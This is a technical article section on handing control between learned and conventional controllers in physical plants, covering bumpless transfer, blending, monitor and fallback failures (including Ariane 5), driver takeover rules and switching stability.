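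Engineers usually build tracking as what Calerga's *PID Windup*, a teaching module, describes as an extra feedback path around the integrator. In Sala's version, the integral term grows at the rate

Kᵢe + Kₜ(u_actual − u),

where Kₜ is the tracking gain. The second part pulls the idle controller's output u towards the actual command. With a constant error, u settles at a distance of Kᵢe/Kₜ from it. In the example, a tracking gain of 10 per second leaves a gap of only 0.1 points, while a gain of 0.1 per second leaves 10 points. Stopping the Kᵢe part while the controller is idle removes the gap altogether.

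Commercial products include this function. MathWorks sells a PID block with a tracking mode for before the controller takes over and a control mode for afterwards. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial version in which the automatic controller starts from the last manual output. If the controller has no integral term, the software adjusts a constant bias instead, unless the engineer has disabled that feature. In every version, the idle controller must receive the command that is reaching the plant.

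### Bumpless transfer for other controllers

Bumpless transfer refers to methods that prevent a jolt at a hand-off. Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) introduced one, known as Hanus's conditioning technique, that also covers nonlinear controllers with many inputs and outputs. It corrects the controller's memory for any difference between the command the controller calculates and the one the plant receives.

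The correction uses a "realizable reference", the setpoint at which the controller would have calculated the command that the plant received. The controller then updates its memory as if this were the real setpoint. In the PI example, with the valve at 70 and the integral term at 40, the controller would have calculated 70 if the error had been (70 − 40)/5 = 6 units. The integral term therefore rises at 0.5 × 6 = 3 points per second. The rise slows as the integral term approaches 70, where it settles.

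When the real error is 2, tracking sets the integral term to 60 and the valve stays still, while conditioning sets it to 70 and the valve jumps to 80 at the hand-off. Conditioning thus turns the hand-off into an ordinary setpoint change, since a PI controller that had been holding the plant steady at its present level would make the same 10-point jump if an operator raised the setpoint by 2 units.

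Yamé and Kinnaert call this conditioned transfer, a term they take from Peng and colleagues. They prefer this meaning of "bumpless" because it concerns the plant's behaviour after the switch. Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996), in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, judge conditioning the best protection against wind-up in usual applications, except for plants with very restrictive actuator limits.

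The conditioning calculation above divides by the proportional gain, so it fails for a controller whose output does not respond immediately to its input. *Linear quadratic bumpless transfer* (Turner and Walker, 2000) avoids this limitation for linear controllers. The method feeds the idle controller an artificial input that brings its output close to the active controller's. It chooses this input by minimising a weighted combination of two differences, one between the controllers' outputs and the other between the artificial input and the real one. Engineers can adjust both weights, and can do the hard part of the calculation in advance by solving a single matrix equation.

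The method relies on an accurate model of the idle controller. *Steady-state bumpless transfer under controller uncertainty using the state/output feedback topology* reports that the method left bumps in several industrial applications because the controllers differed significantly from their models. Zheng, Basar and Bentsman (2009) describe a remedy that also measures the idle controller's actual output and adds an integral term to remove the remaining difference.

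Zaccarian and Teel (2005), in *The L2 (l2) bumpless transfer problem for linear plants*, define success by the plant's output instead of the command. They specify an ideal response after the switch and guarantee a limit on the total squared difference between the real and ideal responses. This measure is closer to what the plant's operator cares about. But their method adds a copy of the plant's dynamics to each controller, and Yamé and Kinnaert warn that it may fail without an accurate enough plant model.

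Where no such model exists, engineers can set the incoming controller's memory from recent data. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) switches between two controllers, one that maximises power and one that holds it at a target. At each switch, it sets the incoming controller's memory so that the last input and output that controller would have had match the real ones as closely as possible. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) has only a crude model of a fluid flow. When it replaces a large controller with a simplified version, it sets the simplified controller's memory from the signal recorded during the preceding transient.

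Controllers can also share one memory instead of each keeping its own while idle. Yamé and Kinnaert rewrite a set of linear controllers this way. The shared memory receives the command actually sent to the plant, and the controllers differ only in the formula that turns this memory into a command. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) achieves something similar with controllers that calculate only changes in the command. One shared integrator adds up the changes and keeps the total within the actuator's limits. In an experiment, transfers between a PI controller and a more elaborate one were smooth both at rest and during a transient.

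### Rate limits and timed blending

Engineers can also smooth the command after it leaves the controllers, which works even if one of them is a black box. A rate limit caps how fast the command may change. With a cap of 5 points per second, the valve in the first example takes 6 seconds to move from 70% to 40%. But the plant doesn't receive the fallback's command during those seconds, so the fallback's integral term can wind up unless it tracks the limited command. A rate limit that stays in place after the hand-off also slows later corrections, which can destabilise a fast plant.

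Timed blending mixes the two commands over a fixed period T:

u = (1 − λ)u_old + λu_new,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 during that period. *Adaptive Tracking of a Single-Rigid-Body Character in Various Environments* (2023) provides evidence from learned controllers that make a simulated figure run, walk and jump. An instant switch worked when the two movements differed in speed by no more than 30%, or when both controllers were exceptionally robust. A switch counted as successful if the figure did not fall within 20 seconds. For larger differences the researchers blended over one second, which took the figure smoothly from a fast walk at 1.8 m/s to a run at 3.6 m/s.

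Mixing two controllers that each stabilize a plant can make it unstable. For example, a plant might have two quantities, x and y, that should both return to zero. Under controller A, x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −y. Under controller B, x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate −y + 4x. Either controller alone brings both quantities to zero. Under an equal mixture, the rates are −x + 2y and −y + 2x, so if x and y start at the same nonzero value, both grow exponentially. The plant is unstable at any fixed mixture between about 7% and 93% of controller B, so blending quickly from one controller to the other limits the growth but does not prevent it.

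Stoustrup and Komareji's *A Parameterization of Observer-Based Controllers* describes a way to avoid this for linear plants. The algorithm uses the stability proofs of the two original controllers to construct intermediate controllers that keep the plant stable at every stage of the change. It needs the equations of both original controllers, so it does not apply directly to a black-box controller.

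### A blended hand-over in a tokamak

A tokamak is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and the currents in its coils determine the plasma's shape. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a neural network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network calculates target currents for the coils from a target shape and live estimates of the plasma's internal properties. Conventional controllers then set the voltages that produce those currents, and also control the plasma's position and total current. In a 2022 reinforcement-learning experiment on the same machine, by contrast, the network set the voltages directly.

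TCV's standard control system starts the plasma, so each pulse needs a hand-over. In pulse 87970, the conventional controllers followed pre-programmed targets until 0.175 seconds. Over the next 0.025 seconds, the system blended these targets linearly into those from the network. The conventional controllers run at 10,000 steps per second, so the blend lasted about 250 steps. They stayed in the loop throughout, so there was no idle period in which their memory could become outdated.

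After the hand-over, the network controlled a double-null plasma, whose magnetic boundary has one crossing point at the top and one at the bottom. On average, it balanced the two points more accurately than the standard controllers or a fast conventional balancing controller did in similar pulses. Wang and colleagues caution that the fast controller relied on a simplified estimate of the magnetic field, which may have biased it.

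Later in the pulse, an alarm triggered an early shutdown, as the researchers had planned. The plasma's current and height came down under control, but the machine's protection system classed the rapid fall in current as a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. It then disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. The cause was a conflict between the new shutdown and an older safety system, not the blend. However, Wang and colleagues report no measurement of the plasma's response during the 0.025 seconds of blending, so the evidence for a smooth hand-over is that the plasma remained under good control afterwards.

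They also found that the network and the conventional controllers can still conflict after a smooth start. For example, the network may request a change in coil current that the position controller is trying to reverse. They recommend limiting how quickly the requested currents can change.

### When the average is worse than either command

Blending can also cause an accident that either controller would have avoided. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead, so it has 3 seconds to move aside. The learned controller steers left with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², and the fallback steers right with the same acceleration. Either command, held for 3 seconds, would move the car 4.5 metres to one side.

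If the switch blends the two commands over 2 seconds, the car first moves left and then straightens as the fallback's share of the command grows. When the blend ends, the car is 0.67 metres left of its original line and has no sideways speed. In the last second before impact, the fallback moves it half a metre back to the right, and it hits the obstacle about 17 centimetres off-centre.

Blending suits cases where the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that every command between two safe ones is also safe. If a plant can run safely with a valve at 40% or 70%, it can often run safely at 55%. But if a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, blending those two commands can steer it into the obstacle.

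Wang and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they changed the target shape during a pulse. If the system described both shapes with the same kinds of boundary points, it blended the shapes. But a plasma that rests against a solid surface and one with a magnetic crossing point have no obvious intermediate description, so for that change the system blended the coil currents instead.

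The monitor should check the blended command as well as the two commands that go into it. This is easier with a filter that enforces the barrier condition ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0. If the plant's equations are linear in the command and two commands satisfy this condition at the same instant, any mixture of them does too. A filter placed after the blend also catches a mixture in which one of the commands is unsafe. If the two controllers favour opposite sides of an obstacle, however, it is simpler to commit to one and give it full command.

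### Smoothness or speed in an emergency

In a forced fallback, the blend fades out a command that the monitor has just rejected. Halfway through the blend, half of that command still reaches the plant. The safety calculation for the switch usually assumes that the fallback has full control from the moment it takes effect, so the designer must add the blending time to the calculation.

For the car heading towards a wall at 20 m/s, the minimum switching distance was 49.8 metres, including a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the switch blends over one second from the learned controller's acceleration of 3 m/s² to the fallback's braking at 5 m/s², the car covers about 21.1 metres during the blend and ends it at 19.9 m/s. It then needs another 39.6 metres to stop. The minimum switching distance rises to about 66.8 metres, 17 metres more than without the blend. If the designer doesn't account for the blend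 and leaves the switch at 49.8 metres, the car hits the wall at about 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

Tracking adds no such delay, because it prepares the fallback before the hand-off. But it makes the fallback's first command equal to the learned controller's last one. In the PI example with an error of 2, the valve starts at 70% and then moves by only one percentage point per second, which is too slow if the valve position itself is dangerous. Conditioned transfer suits a forced fallback better, because it fits the fallback's memory to the plant and lets the command jump if necessary.

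A fallback with little memory can often take over at once without a jolt. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes NASA flight tests of a small uncrewed aircraft whose autopilot used an aerodynamic model learned in flight. In normal conditions, a remote pilot repeatedly handed control to the autopilot at various headings, bank angles and speeds, and the researchers saw no significant transients. In one test, the pilot flew the aircraft close to a stall before engaging the autopilot, which recovered it. The main attitude loops calculate their commands from current measurements and have no integral term. An adaptive part, used in some flights, does have memory, but the researchers prove that the effect of an error in its initial state disappears after one time step. The flight evidence is qualitative because the paper does not give the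 size of the transients at each hand-off.

Switching instantly can be dangerous. A sudden full brake command can make the wheels skid, and a valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave through its pipes. The safety calculation should therefore use a braking or closing rate for the fallback that the machine can withstand from the first moment. If there is distance to spare, the hand-off can be gentler.

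## What can fail on the conventional side?

The safety proof for a wrapper assumes that the monitor has correct information about the plant and that the fallback works when it takes over. Either assumption can fail, and there is usually no further safeguard if one does.

### Wrong measurements and shared sensors

The monitor works from an estimate of the plant's state, and a small error in the estimate can use up the whole safety margin. The car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s has to hand over control at 49.8 metres. If its speed sensor reads 19 m/s, the monitor calculates a switching distance of 45.4 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h.

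A monitor can allow for sensor error by calculating with the worst value that the error permits. If the sensor can read 1 m/s too low, the monitor should treat a reading of 20 m/s as 21 and hand over at 54.4 metres. The drawback is that hand-offs happen earlier and more often, as in the racing-car tests of Musau and colleagues.

Smoothing a noisy measurement can hide a real danger, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found with a wheeled delivery robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The robot has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its monitor estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. With 5 points on either side, the estimate follows sharp bends closely, but noise causes needless hand-offs. Using 30 averages out the noise, but the monitor can then underestimate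 a sharp bend and miss the danger. The researchers used 30 on the real robot to avoid the needless hand-offs.

The danger is greater when the monitor and the learned controller use the same sensor. If a rangefinder reports 100 metres to a wall that is 50 metres away, the learned controller accelerates and the monitor detects no problem. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps only to the extent that the two sensors fail independently. If each is dangerously wrong for one hour in 10,000, independent sensors would both be wrong in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one fault in a hundred affects both, through a common cause such as ice or a shared power supply, both would be wrong about once in a million hours. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer faults. Even so, when two sensors disagree, the monitor can't tell from their readings alone which is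 wrong, so it must either assume the more dangerous reading is correct or consult a third sensor.

### Missed deadlines

A check that finishes too late gives no protection. Engineers can design the switch so that the fallback takes over unless the monitor sends an approval signal in time, or they can keep a safe plan stored, as Black-Box Simplex does. With either design, a late check causes a needless hand-off, and both need a timer that works even if the monitor's program has frozen.

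Engineers can also do most of the calculation in advance. Jäger and colleagues used about 100 minutes of computing time for each version of their fallback, so the monitor only has to look up and combine stored results while the robot drives. Across 81,749 checks on the real robot, the average check took 0.028 milliseconds and the slowest took 4.13, out of the 50 available. But the stored results cover only the path curvatures the engineers chose beforehand.

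The slowest check took nearly 150 times as long as the average, and the researchers want a formal timing analysis to find out why. Measurements alone can't rule out missed deadlines. If n independent checks all finish on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The checks on this robot cover only 68 minutes of driving, so that limit is 2.6 missed deadlines an hour.

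### Hazards the monitor has no variable for

The delivery robot's monitor tracks only the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. A pedestrian standing on the path changes neither, so the monitor would not react.

The equations behind the check can also leave out some of the robot's real behaviour. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations as the safety analysis, and found that predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within 1 metre of the path. The real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond. With the same one-step prediction, it broke the 1-metre limit 27 times in 48 interventions by the fallback, and once strayed more than 11 metres from the path.

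The remedy was to look further ahead. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the real robot had no violations in 70 interventions and never strayed more than 0.68 metres. But that margin came from trial and error, so there is no proof that it would hold on another surface or at another speed. Even a system with a failure rate of about 4% could succeed 70 times in a row.

Sometimes the monitor checks the right variable but uses the wrong value for it. Berrueta and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying past an obstacle whose exact size was unknown. One safety filter assumed a radius of 0.30 metres, smaller than any obstacle in the test, and the quadrotor collided in all 20 trials. Two methods with a fallback that allowed for the largest possible obstacle had no collisions. This comparison shows the effect of a wrong assumption more than the quality of the filter, which did keep the quadrotor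 clear of an obstacle of the assumed size.

Engineers can reduce such gaps by listing hazards systematically, adding sensors to detect them and stating the conditions in which the wrapper may operate, but the list will still omit any hazards that nobody thought of.

### False alarms and loosened limits

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, there will be a needless hand-off every 2.8 hours on average, or more than 3,000 a year in a plant that runs all year. To reduce this to one a year, the chance per check would have to be about 1 in 315 million.

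Suppose a real danger arises once in 1,000 hours. Operators then see 360 false alarms for every real one, and anyone who assumes that an alarm is false will be right 99.7% of the time. Each needless hand-off also reduces output or wastes energy and may jolt the plant, so operators face steady pressure to loosen the limits. Looser limits make alarms rarer, but they also make the hand-off late when a real danger arises. That may not happen for months, so the looser limits seem to work in the meantime. If an operator reduces the car's switching distance from 49.8 to 45 metres, the car hits the wall at about 25 km/h.

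One remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks were independent, the 0.36 needless hand-offs an hour would fall to one in about 32 years. But a sensor fault usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. If half of all false alarms persist to the next check, the rate falls only to 0.18 an hour. The second check also adds 0.1 seconds to the delay, so the car has to switch 3.4 metres earlier.

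Another remedy is to use a filter that slightly alters one command, so that a false alarm disturbs the plant less than a full hand-off would and operators have less reason to interfere. Plant owners can also treat the limits as part of the verified wrapper, which nobody may change without repeating the safety calculation. But operators who can't loosen the limits may turn off the learned controller and lose its benefits.

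### A fallback outside its range

Engineers tune a fallback for the conditions in which they expect to run the plant, and a learned controller may hand over outside them.

A simple loop shows how this can go wrong. Let e be the error at one control step, K the strength of the fallback's correction and g the strength of the plant's response. The error at the next step is

(1 − Kg)e.

Suppose engineers set K to 0.8 where g is 1. Each step then leaves 20% of the error, and the plant settles quickly. If the learned controller has moved the plant to a region where g is 3, each step instead multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4. An error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, so the fallback makes the plant swing more and more widely.

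In their earlier work on path tracking, Jäger and colleagues conclude that engineers must build the assumptions behind the fallback's guarantee into the switch. If the guarantee rests on a simplified model that holds only near normal conditions, the switch has to act before the plant leaves those conditions. This keeps the plant safe but confines the learned controller to the fallback's range, where it may perform little better than the fallback. Engineers can retune the fallback for a wider range, but this usually makes it slower everywhere.

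### Choosing among several fallbacks

A set of fallbacks can cover more states than any single one. The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues uses two versions of a pure pursuit controller. The slow version drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the fast one drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner.

Before the robot runs, a program divides the possible starting states into small cells and the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges. For each combination, it calculates bounds on everywhere the robot could go under each fallback. It keeps a cell if the robot would stay within 1 metre of the path and reach a central region where the fallback is certain to settle it. The choice at run time then works as follows:

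1. The monitor estimates the range of curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery.
2. It predicts the robot's state under the learned controller's command.
3. It looks for a fallback that can recover from that state at every curvature in the range, starting with the one that guarantees the quickest recovery.
4. If it finds one, the learned controller keeps control and the monitor remembers which fallback passed.
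5. If it finds none, the remembered fallback takes over.

During a recovery, the switch can also change to a quicker fallback once the robot reaches a state the quicker one can handle. It never changes back to a slower one in the same recovery, which limits the number of changes.

The researchers tested the design with 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement, in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds.

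| Fallback | Mean distance from path at hand-off | Mean recovery time | Greatest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.406 m | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
| Fast only | 0.392 m | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

With both fallbacks, the robot could stray about 3 centimetres further before the hand-off than with the slow one alone, and it recovered 13% sooner. These gains were modest and did not carry over cleanly to the real robot. With a 0.5-second prediction, the robot never broke the 1-metre limit in a total of 86 interventions using one fallback or the other, but it broke the limit three times in 43 using both. The violations occurred when the fast fallback took over during a recovery. Adding a fallback adds hand-offs, which all rely on the same imperfect model.

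In another test, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove the robot along an urban test track with a prediction of 0.6 seconds. Apart from hand-offs at the start and end of the track, the fallbacks intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. Because the network drove well, these runs hardly tested the wrapper.

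### Recovery by a deadline

A fallback that is proven to return the plant to normal eventually may still take too long, for example if the plant must recover within two seconds. Adhikary and Dey (2026) design fallbacks that meet a deadline in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*. They define a normal operating region inside a larger safe region, and the fallback must return the plant to the normal region in time without leaving the safe one.

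They start with a Lyapunov function and calculate how fast this energy-like quantity has to fall. Let r be the distance from the target state to the nearest edge of the normal region, R the distance to the furthest edge of the safe region, and k the number of control steps before the deadline. At each step, the function must fall by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k).

If R is four times r and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, a deadline of 2.5 seconds requires a fall of about 10% per step, and a deadline of one second requires about 24%. An optimisation program then searches for a controller that achieves the required rate over the largest possible region.

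A tighter deadline shrinks the region from which a controller can recover. Adhikary and Dey considered controllers that run at different rates, so the system can choose a less frequent one to free computing time for other tasks. For the pitching motion of an aircraft, they found nine controllers that met a deadline of 2.5 seconds and five that met a deadline of one second. For an inverted pendulum, eight met 2.5 seconds and three met two seconds, but those for one second could recover from too few states to be usable. In the simulations shown, every trajectory returned in time.

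These guarantees apply to linearised models, which describe a plant accurately only near one operating point, but a forced fallback may well happen far from that point. The proof of the formula also leaves out a constant, M, which is part of the paper's own definition of exponential decay and allows the plant to swing outwards before it settles. If M were 2, the plant could be twice as far from the target at the deadline as the formula implies.

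### Plants that cannot stop

A car's fallback can brake to a standstill, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying until someone solves the problem. The recoverable set must therefore account for whatever the fallback consumes, such as fuel. An aircraft that can circle safely for an hour is not recoverable if the nearest runway is 90 minutes away.

Shutting down can be dangerous, as it was in the planned shutdown of the TCV tokamak. Engineers can instead design the fallback to bring the system all the way to safety, for example by flying an aircraft to a runway and landing it. But this makes the fallback more complex, and simplicity was one of the reasons to trust it.

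### A fallback that nobody has used lately

A fallback that rarely runs can stop working without anyone noticing. A valve may seize, a backup battery may lose its charge, or a software update may change the format of a message the fallback needs. The plant may also have changed since engineers last tuned the fallback.

The chance that the fallback is broken when it has to take over depends on how often engineers test it. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test every T hours, the fallback is out of order for roughly λT/2 of the time. With one fault per 100,000 hours on average, the chance is 4% with yearly tests and less than 0.1% with weekly tests.

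The most reliable way to test the fallback is to let it run the plant regularly, as Luo and colleagues did by alternating controllers daily. Where that costs too much, engineers can check whether the idle fallback's commands match what they expect, although this won't reveal a seized valve. A fallback that passes a test in normal conditions may still fail in the emergencies it is meant to handle.

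### When the backup has the same fault: Ariane 5

Independent faults rarely disable a main system and its backup together, but a shared fault can. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, which had no learned controller, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, ready to take over immediately. They had identical hardware and ran identical software, nearly all of it from the Ariane 4.

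The software included a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On the Ariane 4, it kept running for some time into the flight so that the crew would not have to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more after a brief hold in the countdown. The Ariane 5 did not need this, but its developers kept the feature for commonality with the Ariane 4.

One of the routine's results depended on horizontal speed, which built up much faster on the Ariane 5. About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, that result exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within the next 72-millisecond cycle. Neither could restart in flight, because the rocket's orientation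 is too hard to recalculate after a shutdown.

The main computer therefore had no unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The air pressure then tore off its boosters, which triggered the rocket's self-destruct system.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the designers had planned only for random hardware faults, against which a second identical unit is a sensible defence. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of software error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing those values could not grow too large. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested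 the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on the Ariane 4 had validated the units. A wrapper design that relies on a built-in controller's long service record carries the same risk. The learned controller and the fallback are at least different programs, but they may share sensors, a software library or a model of the plant.

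The inquiry recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also argued that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of shutting down, and that every critical device should have its operating limits stated. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists the corrective measures, which include simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics and reviewing how the rocket manages double failures. Engineers can also have separate teams write the main and backup software, which removes many shared coding errors but not errors in a specification that both teams follow. On the Ariane 5, the order to shut down was in the specification.

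### When the fallback is a person

In some cars, the fallback is the driver. Under the UN rules published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible while using a driver assistance system, and so is supposed to keep watching the whole time. Automated lane-keeping systems drive in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, so drivers may be looking at something else when they need to take over.

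Such a driver resembles an idle controller with an out-of-date memory, and has to look at the road and work out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving before steering or braking sensibly. The amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 km/h, or about 36 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes 130 metres. The total stopping distance is about 200 metres if the driver needs two seconds to take over, and about 490 metres if the driver needs ten. Some drivers take over more slowly than others, and the same driver will be slower when absorbed in a film, so a designer who plans for the average leaves the slower half without enough room.

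UN Regulation 157, which governs these systems, therefore does not rely on the driver in an emergency. The text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including failures. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, and the car must immediately suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. This helps the driver catch up with the state of the road, much as tracking keeps an idle controller up to date, but it has no effect on a phone in the driver's hand. The driver can also take over at any time without a demand.

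The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself if the driver does not respond appropriately, for example because they have fallen asleep or lost consciousness. This backup to the driver still depends on the car's own sensors and brakes, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a danger to the traffic behind it.

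## When can the learned controller have control back?

The early Simplex designs had no rule for returning control automatically. Phan and colleagues report that in the 1998 design by Seto and colleagues, a controller that gave an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This suited a system for upgrading software, because a new program that fails probably contains a bug and will fail again unless someone fixes it.

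A learned controller can lose control for less serious reasons, such as a gust of wind or a false alarm. If every fallback were permanent, false alarms alone would end the learned controller's service after an average of 2.8 hours, at the rate calculated earlier.

Leaving the fallback in control does more harm with some fallbacks than with others. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover whose fallback brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on, so the rover reaches its target only by luck. They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback turns the pump off, which protects the patient from low blood sugar but would be harmful if it lasted. With a working rule for returning control, engineers can keep such fallbacks simple, because the fallback doesn't have to do the system's normal job.

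### Two thresholds and a waiting time

Suppose a learned controller heats a tank by 1 °C per second and the fallback cools it at the same rate. The monitor checks the temperature ten times a second. The fallback has control at 80 °C or above, and the learned controller has it below that. When the tank reaches 80 °C, the fallback cools it to 79.9 °C by the next check. The learned controller then heats it to 80 °C again. Control switches ten times a second, which engineers call chattering. This switching wears out valves and can cause a bump at every hand-off.

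A stricter threshold for returning control makes the hand-offs less frequent. If the learned controller gets control back only at 75 °C, the hand-offs are five seconds apart. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it for the same reason. It must be wider than the random error in the measurement, or noise alone could trigger both thresholds.

A minimum waiting time before the learned controller regains control also helps. Suppose the fallback has a setpoint of 60 °C and must keep control for at least 30 seconds. The tank cools to 60 °C in 20 seconds and stays there for ten. The learned controller then heats it back to 80 °C in 20 seconds, so there are two hand-offs every 50 seconds. Neither method fixes a learned controller that always drives the temperature to the limit, but both slow the cycle. The waiting time must apply only to the return,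 because a minimum time for the learned controller could block a forced fallback.

A long wait can cancel the benefit of the learned controller. In their earlier work on path tracking, Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,190,700 recoveries by the fallback. Among states where the switch relies on the fallback, the slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they made the fallback keep control for at least that long. On a course with square corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed 1.375 metres from the path, past the 1-metre limit. With the wrapper, the robot stayed within 0.71 metres but averaged only 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the fallback alone at 0.490 m/s. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, which is more than half of any straight stretch between corners, since these were only 7.5 or 10 metres long.

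Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, replaced the fixed wait with a threshold on the robot's state. Let V be the energy-like Lyapunov function for the fallback and c its value at the edge of the central region where the fallback is certain to settle the robot. The learned controller gets control back when

V ≤ αc,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the hysteresis. In simulation, changing α from 0.8 to 1 had no consistent effect, probably because even the edge of the central region was already well away from the states that trigger a forced fallback.

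With a half-second prediction, the real robot's average recovery under a single fallback took between 2.0 and 8.8 seconds, depending on the fallback and the curve. These times are shorter than the 12.45 seconds in the earlier work, but the comparison is rough because the robot and fallbacks were different. A threshold also doesn't limit how long a recovery can last. In one test with a shorter prediction, a fallback had control for more than a minute on a sharp curve.

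### Two stable loops can be unstable together

Chattering can make a plant unstable as well as wear out its valves. One example is the plant described earlier that became unstable when its controllers, A and B, were blended. Either controller alone brings the plant's two quantities, x and y, to zero. But under A, x changes at the rate −x + 4y, so a large y can make x grow before it shrinks. Under B, a large x can do the same to y.

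If the switch changes controllers every half-second, each takes over while the other's temporary growth is still large, and both quantities roughly double every second. If it changes every 2.5 seconds, the growth has time to fade, and both quantities shrink by about 31% in each five-second cycle. With regular switching, the quantities shrink overall if the interval between switches is longer than about 2.2 seconds and grow if it is shorter.

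Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved in 1999 that switching among stable linear loops is stable if it is slow enough on average. They allow at most

N₀ + t/τ

hand-offs in any period of length t. Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for a burst of quick hand-offs.

The required value of τ depends on two numbers. Each loop has its own Lyapunov function, which falls while that loop's controller has command. Let λ be a rate at which every such function is certain to fall. At a hand-off, the relevant function changes, and its value can jump by a factor of up to μ. After N hand-offs in time t, the value is therefore at most

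μᴺe^(−λt)

times its starting value. Substituting the limit on N shows that the value shrinks to zero if

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

*Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) states the condition in this form.

In the example, √(x²/16 + y²) is a suitable function for controller A, and √(x² + y²/16) is suitable for controller B. Each falls at a rate of at least λ = 0.5 per second, and one can be up to μ = 4 times the other. The condition therefore requires the average time between hand-offs to exceed ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. This is longer than the 2.2 seconds required for regular switching, because the condition also covers the worst irregular pattern.

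The chatter bound does not affect whether the plant eventually settles, but it matters for safety. A burst of three extra hand-offs can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to 4³ = 64 before it shrinks, which may take the plant past a limit.

Designers should also not assume that a fixed waiting time will still work if it is met only on average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a plant is stable if every interval between switches has a certain minimum length, but not if only the average does. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time to shorten their 12.45-second wait. They would have to calculate that average separately, because their figure comes from simulated recoveries under the fallback alone.

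### Safety when nobody knows if the learned loop is stable

The theorem assumes that every loop is stable. Nobody knows whether a loop that contains a black box is stable, so nobody can calculate λ for that loop.

Later work allows some loops to be unstable. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) describes results that require the stable loops to be active for long enough compared with the unstable ones. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (2024) defines an average stable dwell time, which limits switches into stable loops but not into unstable ones. Designers still need to know how fast the plant can diverge under the learned controller. Suppose the Lyapunov function in the example could grow at 0.25 per second under the learned controller and falls at 0.5 per second under the fallback. After every 10 seconds with the learned controller, the fallback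 would need about 11 seconds to cancel the growth and the jumps at the two hand-offs.

The recoverable set offers a different guarantee that doesn't require the learned loop to be stable. A switch that tests each command from the learned controller keeps the plant in this set, so the plant stays safe however often the two controllers alternate. Phan et al. and Damare et al. conclude that the return rule does not affect safety, so designers can choose it for performance.

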